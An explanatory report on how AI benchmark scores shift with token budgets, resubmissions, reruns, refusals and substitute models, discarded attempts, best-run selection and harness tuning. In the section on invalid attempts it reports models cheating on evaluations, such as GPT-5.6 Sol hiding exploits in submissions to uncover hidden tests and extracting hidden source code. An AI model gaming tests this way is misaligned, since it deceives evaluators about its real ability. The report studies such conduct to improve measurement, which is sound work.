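The main experiment used three generations of Anthropic's Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4). It tested all six on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines) and the hard version of HealthBench, in which a grader scores medical advice against criteria written by doctors.

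The researchers added data that AISI had already collected on two hacking tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

In the main experiment, every model made five independent attempts, or trajectories, at each task under each of two conditions. In the feedback condition, the software told the model whether a submitted answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting answers in both conditions, which raised scores on all five benchmarks. The hacking tests also had five attempts per task, but only in the feedback condition.

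To draw the success curve, the researchers recorded two numbers for each attempt i. The first, s(i), is its final score: 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 if none was. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there s(i) is the highest score of any submission.) The second, κ(i), is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is then

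S(i, t) = s(i) if κ(i) ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The success curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ S(i, t).

Suppose a model attempts a task five times, with each attempt capped at 10 million tokens. Three attempts succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and the other two fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is then at 20% for 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. The curve can never fall as the budget grows, because a success still counts however many tokens the model uses afterwards.

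Using one set of long attempts to calculate the score at every smaller budget saves a great deal of money, but it assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. METR (2026) points out that an agent that knows its budget may plan differently, just as a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. Scores taken from long attempts can therefore differ from scores measured in separate runs at each budget.

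### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each benchmark's typical published budget with the score at their own cap. The gains in the table are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which is each gain divided by log10(cap / typical budget).

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Mean gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
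|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16K | 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The researchers do not define the ± figures. If these figures describe the spread between models, some models gained much more than the average on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and others gained hardly anything.

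The typical budgets are estimates, because 42 of the 61 sources the researchers consulted for the seven benchmarks gave no token limit. For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the researchers treated published limits on output tokens as limits on all tokens. This makes the starting budget somewhat too strict and could slightly overstate the gain.

More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget about 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the study, suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model that gives medical advice without tools cannot check its answers in these ways. McFadyen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the grader or the harness hid an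 improvement.

Raising the Terminal-Bench budget from its usual 7.3 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by only 1.3 points, although the researchers report that all six models were still improving at the cap. The gain was small mainly because the larger budget is only 37% higher. Per tenfold increase in tokens, scores rose almost as much on Terminal-Bench as on FrontierMath.

The threshold for "still improving" is also low. The researchers calculated the slope over the last doubling of the budget,

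g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log10(2),

and counted a model as still improving if g was at least 1 point per tenfold increase. That requires a rise of only 0.3 points between 5 and 10 million tokens. With 86 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes among 430 attempts are enough.

The top of Terminal-Bench's usual range, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median task has a limit of 15 minutes, so most attempts in an ordinary run are stopped much earlier than the table implies. In its follow-up, AISI reports that Terminal-Bench scores are still improving at ten times the usual budget. That multiple fits the bottom of the range, about 1 million tokens.

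Terminal-Bench was also where models most often ran out of tokens. Without feedback, 34% of attempts used up the budget, compared with at most 8% on the other four benchmarks. The rest ended because a language model judged that the last three or more submissions were essentially the same answer. A flat curve on the other four may therefore mean that the models ran out of new answers in this harness, and a different setup might have made use of the remaining tokens.

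The same number of tokens can also go to one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A report that gives only the total number of tokens per task leaves out how they were divided among attempts.

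The study has several limits:

- It used subsets of the benchmarks, so its absolute scores are not comparable with published ones. The FrontierMath subset has only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half additional problems per model. The problems are also public, and newer models may have seen them in training.
- Every model in the main experiment used the same simple harness. Another one might have produced higher scores or a different response to larger budgets.
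- An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The curves therefore show whether a model found a correct answer, which is more generous than asking whether a user would have received it.

These limits cast more doubt on the size of the gains than on the finding that benchmarks respond differently to larger budgets. The 12 FrontierMath problems are too few for a precise estimate, but HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam had 100 tasks each, and their scores responded very differently to far larger budgets.

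### Scores that are still rising

If a model solves 40% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, the evaluator has shown that it can solve at least 45% in that harness. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound because a larger budget may add later successes but cannot erase earlier ones. The result is a lower bound only with respect to the budget, since lucky attempts in a small sample or a model that exploited a flaw in the grader can still inflate the score.

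AISI's hacking tests provide the clearest examples of how token limits affect results. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size required about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

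No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. Its average of 22 steps is therefore a lower bound on what it could complete with more tokens.

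OpenAI cites AISI's cyber-range research for an improvement of "up to 59%" between 10 and 100 million tokens, but does not say whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. AISI's results for The Last Ones suggest that it is relative. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps (50%) with up to 100 million tokens, so it cannot have gained 59 points. Mythos Preview could have gained that much only if it had completed about three steps with 10 million tokens. A relative gain of 59% would fit Opus 4.6 if it had completed about ten steps with 10 million tokens. Neither OpenAI's post nor the text of AISI's gives the number of steps at 10 million tokens, so this is an inference.

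Part of any difference between the two budgets' averages on this range could also be due to chance, because AISI made so few runs. For several models, it ran fewer attempts up to 100 million tokens than up to 10 million. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had five of the longer runs and 15 of the shorter ones.

Token limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs for the task, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with an 80% success rate when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate when given 50 million. For models released over the year before the July 2026 post, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget because newer models made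 better use of the extra tokens.

### Expected cost per successful solve

Most evaluations fix a budget and report the score. METR also describes the reverse, which is to fix a target score and report the spending needed to reach it. For tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly, a related measure is the expected cost per successful solve. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines it for a single problem as

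expected cost per solve = C / R,

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/R. When R is zero, the cost is infinite.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per attempt needs 20 attempts on average, at an expected cost of $200, but there is a 36% chance that the first 20 attempts will all fail.

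A larger token budget raises both C and R, so the cost per solve can move in either direction. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on one task at three budgets:

| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10M | $4 | 16% | $25 |
| 50M | $12 | 24% | $50 |

The largest budget gives the highest success rate, but the middle one costs the least per solution. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found the same pattern on difficult hacking tasks. Cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose because the additional tokens increasingly went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

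One version of cost per success divides the total cost of all attempts by the total number of successes, which can hide differences between tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $10, and a model solves one task half the time and never solves another. With equal numbers of attempts at each, the combined cost per success is $40. Calculated separately, it is $20 for the first task and infinite for the second.

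OpenAI recommends reporting expected cost alongside success rate because a low rate can still matter when attempts are cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average hacking attempt cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, a 5% success rate would mean about $200 per success, which many attackers could afford. The calculation leaves out the cost of checking each result, so it suits tasks with an obvious sign of success, such as a captured flag, better than tasks that need an expert to review every answer.

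## Regeneration: second submissions, reruns and discarded attempts

The model in the 100-problem example solves 48% of the problems on an average run. An evaluator could publish 52% by letting it submit another answer after a wrong one, rerunning attempts that crashed, passing a task to a second model when the first refuses, dropping attempts as invalid, or making five full runs and publishing the best. The score would look the same in a results table whichever method was used. Each practice suits some purposes, but they change the score by different amounts and need different disclosures.

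### Submitting again within a task

In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each submission, the software prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach, with or without feedback on whether the answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points the average score rose from the first submission to the highest level the models reached.

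| Benchmark | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +6.4 | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +10.4 | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench Hard | +14.2 | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +14.4 | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 / 13 |

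For this comparison, the researchers split HealthBench's partial-credit scores into successes and failures at the median of 0.38.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The reported gains and the ratios between first and final scores imply that first submissions were correct about 24% of the time, with or without feedback. Further submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. The models had no tools on this test and could not check their answers. Without feedback, 98% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, whereas being told that an answer was wrong prompted it to try another.

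SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark on which feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success. On Terminal-Bench, models with feedback made most of their gain in far fewer submissions, but the increase in their success rate could be due to chance.

All of these gains depend on the study's rule of crediting any correct submission. Suppose the right answer is 15 and the model submits 14, then 15, then 14. It passes under this rule but would fail if only the last submission counted, and a user who took the model's final answer would have the wrong one. Crediting any correct submission has the same weakness as pass@k, because the evaluator needs the answer key to know which submission was right. With feedback, the two rules agree on most tasks because the attempt stops at the first fully correct answer, but the feedback gives the model information from the answer key.

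When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission instead, the scores without feedback fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to find a correct patch and keep it. This can only be true when the last submission is counted, because counting the first would remove the whole 12.7-point gain. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

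Repeated submissions also give an unreliable grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it has a 23% chance of accepting at least one of 13 wrong submissions. Multiple-choice questions are worse, because a model with feedback can try each option until one is right. McFadyen and colleagues removed these questions from Humanity's Last Exam and used a language model to grade the rest. They checked the grader in a related analysis, which divided the token budget among separate attempts, and found that unreliable grading did not explain the gains there.

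*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared coding agents with simple retry rules on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One rule reran the model up to five times if its program failed the example tests in the problem description. Another raised the sampling temperature with each retry, and a third switched to a more expensive model. Raising the temperature was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents tested, and it cost less. Some of the improvement that researchers had credited to an agent's design could therefore have come from its extra tries. These retries did not use the answer key, because the example tests came with the problem and a user would have had them too.

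Resubmission with feedback is a fair test when users can check answers reliably, but it is less realistic for open-ended expert questions. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmission because they solved more tasks the first time, so allowing it can make progress between generations look smaller. This trend is weak because it is based on only six models.

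The report should state how many submissions the model could make, what feedback it received after each one and which submission counted. If the report also gives the score for first submissions, readers can see how much the extra ones added.

### Reruns after technical failures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR often has to restart evaluation runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. METR launches six independent runs for each task, about 1,000 in total. In theory these should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

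If a server crashes halfway through a task, counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability. A rerun corrects this without inflating the score, as long as the crash was as likely to interrupt a good attempt as a bad one. The score can still be too high if evaluators check failed attempts for faults more closely than successful ones, or if faults are more common on difficult tasks.

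Evaluators have more reason to inspect failed attempts than successful ones. If the evaluator in the 100-problem example finds a technical irregularity in one in ten failed attempts and reruns those attempts once, the expected score rises from 48% to 49.2%, even if none of the irregularities caused a failure. Rerunning every failed attempt once would raise it to 60%, which is pass@2. Rerunning the same proportion of successful attempts as well would remove the bias, because some of them would then fail.

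Some faults, such as timeouts, can depend on difficulty. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task finish quickly and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half take longer and would succeed 20% of the time if the evaluator waited. The true success rate is 40%. If every slow attempt times out, counting timeouts as failures gives 30%, and repeating each timed-out attempt until one finishes gives 60%. An attempt that exceeds the task's time budget should therefore count as a failure, while one that times out because of a faulty server may justify a rerun.

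McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single call to the model reached a 90-minute limit. This probably did little to favour quick attempts, because a call that reached the limit was more likely stuck than working on a hard problem. Each call allowed at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, and a model that took 90 minutes to produce that many would be writing only about three per second.

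Evaluators can also prevent technical failures instead of repeating failed attempts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it changed its harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1 because the way the old one waited for commands caused more timeouts. At the "xhigh" effort setting, the old harness had 2.7 times as many timeouts as the new one. Anthropic also let tasks use three times the memory before its servers stopped them. Such changes make scores less noisy but harder to compare with scores from the old setup.

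Readers need to know which errors trigger a rerun, how many attempts the evaluator repeated, and whether the rule also covered successful attempts. Setting the rule before anyone sees the scores prevents an evaluator from finding a technical excuse to rerun a disappointing result. If an evaluator repairs a task partway through an evaluation, it needs to rerun older models on the repaired version before their scores are comparable.

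### Refusals and substitute models

Unlike a crash, a refusal is often intended behavior in the released product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and adds further safeguards to Fable 5 for general use. Programs called classifiers detect content on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request automatically goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app shows the user which model answered.

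On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safety refusal stopped the model and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5's score therefore partly reflects the performance of Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on its own.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 attempts. If it did the same for Fable 5, then about 93 attempts involved the substitute, and 375 of the 445 succeeded. The number of successes among those 93 attempts is unknown, but these totals limit what the score could have been under other rules:

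| Treatment of a refusal | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 continues the task | 84.3% |
| The attempt counts as a failure | Between 63% and 79% |
| The attempt does not count at all | Between 80% and 100% |

The lower end of each range assumes Opus 4.8 completed all 93 attempts, and the upper end assumes it completed only 23. The choice of rule could therefore matter more than the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

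The substitution also seems to have lowered Fable 5's score by more than the models' overall scores would explain. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark, so if it had taken over a representative fifth of the attempts, Fable 5 should have lost about 1.1 points, but it lost 3.7. The classifiers may have stopped Fable 5 on tasks where Opus 4.8 was particularly weak, or Opus 4.8 may have had trouble continuing work that another model had started. The extra loss could also be due to chance, since two averages over 445 attempts can easily differ by a couple of points.

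A score with substitution is appropriate for a product that makes the same substitution. It fits Anthropic's apps, but the company's API does not switch models by default, so developers who keep the default should expect more unfinished tasks. It would be a misleading measure of what Fable 5's weights can do, and Anthropic gives the Mythos 5 score for that purpose. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program from its compiled version, because the classifiers block the core task and a score with substitution would have measured mostly Opus 4.8.

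An evaluator can also ask the same model again. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time at random, one retry reduces the share of unanswered requests to 9%. Retrying makes sense in a test of what a persistent user could obtain, but it overstates how often somebody who asks once would get help. An evaluator who wants to measure capability alone can avoid the problem by testing a version without the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

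OpenAI recommends that reports state whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised. If a substitute model answered in place of the one that refused, the report also needs to name the substitute and give its separate score. Anthropic reports all of this for Terminal-Bench. It doesn't report how often a substitute was used on SWE-bench Pro, but Fable 5 scored 80.0% on that benchmark and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so any effect was probably small.

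### Attempts judged invalid

Sometimes a model passes the grader without doing the task. METR (2026) calls this cheating when the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

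AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need a rule for whether to count attempts that involve cheating as failures, count them as successes or discard them. This choice greatly changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve falls to 50%. For each of the three rules, the table shows the success rate on a single task with six attempts and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

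| | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating attempts discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example task: 2 honest successes, 1 honest failure, 3 cheating attempts | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Example task: 6 cheating attempts | 0% | No data | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon | 11.3 hours | 71 hours | Over 270 hours |
| 95% confidence interval | 5 to 40 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Not given |

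Discarding cheating attempts gives the model neither credit nor blame for them, but it assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as it did on the honest ones. It also removes a task completely if the model cheated on every attempt. This happened on several of the long tasks that were most informative about GPT-5.6 Sol, which left METR with little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The upper end of the confidence interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

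METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This gives the model no credit for work it did not do, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures whether the model can get a passing grade by any means. That may interest someone who studies how models exploit software, but it is poor evidence that the model can do the assigned work.

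METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, which alone rules out two of the estimates. METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of others.

GPT-5.4 is a less extreme example. According to OpenAI, METR's first pass would have produced a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. METR flags suspicious attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR finalizes the scores. An evaluator who skipped this review might have published a figure about twice as high, even without rerunning or discarding any attempts.

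METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A rerun with a clearer prohibition could therefore show whether the model can solve the task without cheating. But if only one model gets the clearer instructions, its score is no longer comparable with the other models' scores.

Anthropic also counts some invalid successes as failures. For Humanity's Last Exam with web search, it blocks sites known to discuss the questions, has a language model review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and marks confirmed cases as incorrect. Marking them incorrect can only lower the score, and it may penalise a model that would have found the answer by itself.

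For ProgramBench, Anthropic excluded whole tasks instead. It ran each task's original program through the hidden tests and removed the 34 of 200 tasks where that program scored below 0.9. This is reasonable, because a correct reconstruction could fail those tests too. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on the remaining 166 tasks, depending on how many working sessions it had. If it had averaged, say, 60% on the excluded tasks with the number of sessions that gave the 93% score, its score on all 200 would have been about 87%. A score on the 166 tasks therefore should not be compared directly with another developer's score on all 200.

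Anthropic's criterion has the advantage of not depending on how the tested model performed. If an evaluator inspects only the tasks that a model failed, every faulty task they remove will be a failure, so the removals can only raise the model's score. For any exclusion, the report needs to give the criterion, the number of tasks or attempts removed, and the score with them included. OpenAI recommends that evaluators also explain why they disqualified successes and how much the result depends on that judgment, as METR did by publishing all three estimates.

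### The best run or the best variant

Even if every attempt is valid, full runs of the same model produce different scores. In the 100-problem example, the variance of the number of problems solved is the sum of p(1 − p) over all problems:

40 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 20 × 0 = 12.

The standard deviation is √12, or about 3.5 of the 100 problems, which is 3.5 percentage points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five runs is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations, or about 4 points, above the mean.

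| Full runs made | Expected score of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 54% |

The best of five runs still scores far below the example's pass@5 of 73%, and the gain from choosing the best run shrinks as the benchmark grows. With 500 problems in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points and choosing the best of five runs adds about 1.8 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

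Differences of this size occur in practice. Anthropic's system card reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Anthropic ran the test and 81% when Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, ran it with the same harness and effort setting. The difference could be due to chance or to the computers the two organisations used.

An evaluator who has already completed five runs can average them without running anything more. In the 100-problem example, the average has a standard error of about 1.5 points and no upward bias. Anthropic's standard configuration for Mythos 5 averages five trials. Reporting the best result is useful when users would also make several attempts and could tell which one was best. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, includes goals such as making a compiler faster, where a user could time five results and keep the fastest. It ranks models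 by both the mean and the best of five trials and labels each ranking.

Developers can also choose among variants of a model. They need to do this, because training produces many intermediate versions, and they want to release a good one. But the variant with the highest test score is likely to be both better than average and luckier than average. If the variants' true abilities and the noise in their scores are independent and roughly normal, the expected lead of the highest score among n variants is

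e(n) × √(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true ability, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Only the fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead reflects a real difference.

Suppose a developer tests ten variants once each on the 100 problems. Their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise is 3.5 points, as before. On average, the winner's measured score will be about 6.2 points above the average of the ten, but its true score will be only about 1.5 points above. The other 4.7 points are luck and will disappear, on average, if the developer tests the winner again.

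In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could privately test multiple model variants on Chatbot Arena before a release and choose which scores to make public. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine each model's rating. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4 in 2025. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, the copies received different ratings, so a company could gain from testing several variants even if they were all equally good.

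With 27 equally good variants, the best rating should exceed the average by about two standard deviations of the noise. The number of variants alone is not enough to calculate how much any published rating gained, because the gain also depends on how many votes each variant received and how much the variants differed. Choosing the best-rated variant does not affect later votes, so an inflated rating should move back towards the model's true level if the leaderboard keeps collecting votes. Any real advantage in winning votes would remain, including one in style or tone that matters little for other uses.

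A model's name may also cover more than one version. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses the final versions unless it specifies otherwise. It says in a footnote that the ProgramBench result for Opus 4.8 came from a near-final version.

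A report can make this kind of selection visible by giving the exact version, the number of full runs and variants tested, and the rule for choosing among them. The developer can then rerun the chosen variant, preferably on tasks that were not used to choose it, and publish that score.

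## Tuning of prompts and harnesses

An evaluator can also change the setup between runs by rewording the prompt, adding a tool or altering what the model remembers. These changes can affect scores more than switching to a new model does. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, credit METR with showing as early as 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered more than differences between model versions on some agent tasks. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day and the same benchmark, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

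### The tuning loop

Evaluators usually tune prompts and harnesses in a loop. They run the model on a sample of tasks and read the transcripts, which record what the model read, wrote and did. If the setup seems to have caused some of the failures, they change the prompt, tools or memory and run the sample again.

OpenAI went through this loop with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, ARC Prize scores each completed level as

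level score = (h / a)², up to a cap,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns only 25% for the level. Forgetting what it has already tried therefore costs a model points even if it eventually finishes.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at other games. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts, its staff read some of the transcripts and saw the model spend a long time on each action while making little progress. They traced much of the trouble to two features of ARC Prize's harness:

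- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them.
- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a harness needs a rule for handling long sessions. OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched from dropping old messages to compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long. If a model learns early in a game that a red switch opens a door, the summary can preserve that fact in one line, but it can also omit it or get it wrong. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and manageability.

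With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Compaction also helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's simulated networks in the earlier example, because an agent that breaks into a network may find a password near the start of a session and need it much later.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a more systematic way to read transcripts. ARC Prize writes a correct strategy for each game, has a coding agent compare the model's reasoning with that strategy, and then looks for failures that recur across games. Recurring failures are more likely to have a general cause, so fixing them is more likely to help on unexamined games.

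### Tuning on the scored tasks

Suppose the evaluator in the 100-problem example notices from the transcripts that ten of the harder problems require answers in metric units. Adding a sentence about units to the prompt raises the success rate on those ten from 30% to 90%, and the overall score from 48% to 54%. On a fresh set where only one problem in a hundred depends on units, the same sentence would add 0.6 points. Rerunning the new prompt on the original problems would not reveal this difference, because the 6-point gain on those problems is repeatable.

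ARC Prize published an extreme example of such a harness. It replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game, whatever the ability of the model inside it.

The usual protection is a development set, a group of tasks excluded from the reported score. The evaluator tunes on these tasks, then freezes the prompt and harness before running the remaining tasks. The score is then not inflated by fixes for particular tasks or by luck that made one prompt look better than another during tuning. However, the score is noisier because it comes from fewer tasks. If the evaluator reserves 30 of the 100 problems, in the same proportions, the standard deviation of a full run rises from 3.5 points on all 100 to 4.1 points on the other 70.

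A held-out test set protects less against overfitting each time the evaluator sees the test score and then adjusts the harness. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and states in its testing policy that developers should not use these evaluations as a development tool. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. Readers need to know which set is harder to interpret that gap, but ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent on this. The March 2026 paper describes the public games as easier than the private games, while the current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games.

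A development set also cannot show whether a harness is useful outside the benchmark. A harness full of strategies for ARC-like games might do well on hidden games but be useless elsewhere, which ARC Prize calls domain-specific overfitting. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three games and tested them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. ARC Prize took this as evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game was among the three, so the results show that gains carry over to some unfamiliar games and not others.

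OpenAI probably tuned two general settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the games it was scored on, because it studied the model's attempts and then reported a score on the public set. But settings this general can encode little about a particular game, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and Codex, so overfitting is a weak explanation for a 25-point gain.

### Uneven effort

OpenAI investigated because the score looked too low. Evaluators who look for faults only when a score disappoints them will miss the faults that raise scores. Suppose a fifth of evaluations contain a fault that lowers the score by 10 points, and another fifth contain one that raises it by 10. If evaluators fix only the faults that lower scores, published scores will be 2 points too high on average. In a test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators may welcome a low score, and if they stop looking for faults too soon,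 the score will be biased downwards.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports their criticism alongside Fortune's finding that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra had changed after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave the milder explanation that the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. The edits alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and some of the edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models.

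Evaluators can also tune the setup for one model but not its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which used the official harness. OpenAI had improved the setup for its own model and tested it on the public games, whereas official scores come from the semi-private games.

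Opus 5 also scores far higher with a harness built around it. NVIDIA ran it in AVO, an agent system with persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck, and reported 100% on the public games. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference from 30% as a measure of AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation setup also differed. It doesn't say which games it used while adapting AVO to the benchmark, so the amount of overfitting is unknown. Even so, the result shows that the difference between 38.3% and 30.2% is weak evidence of which model is better.

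### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

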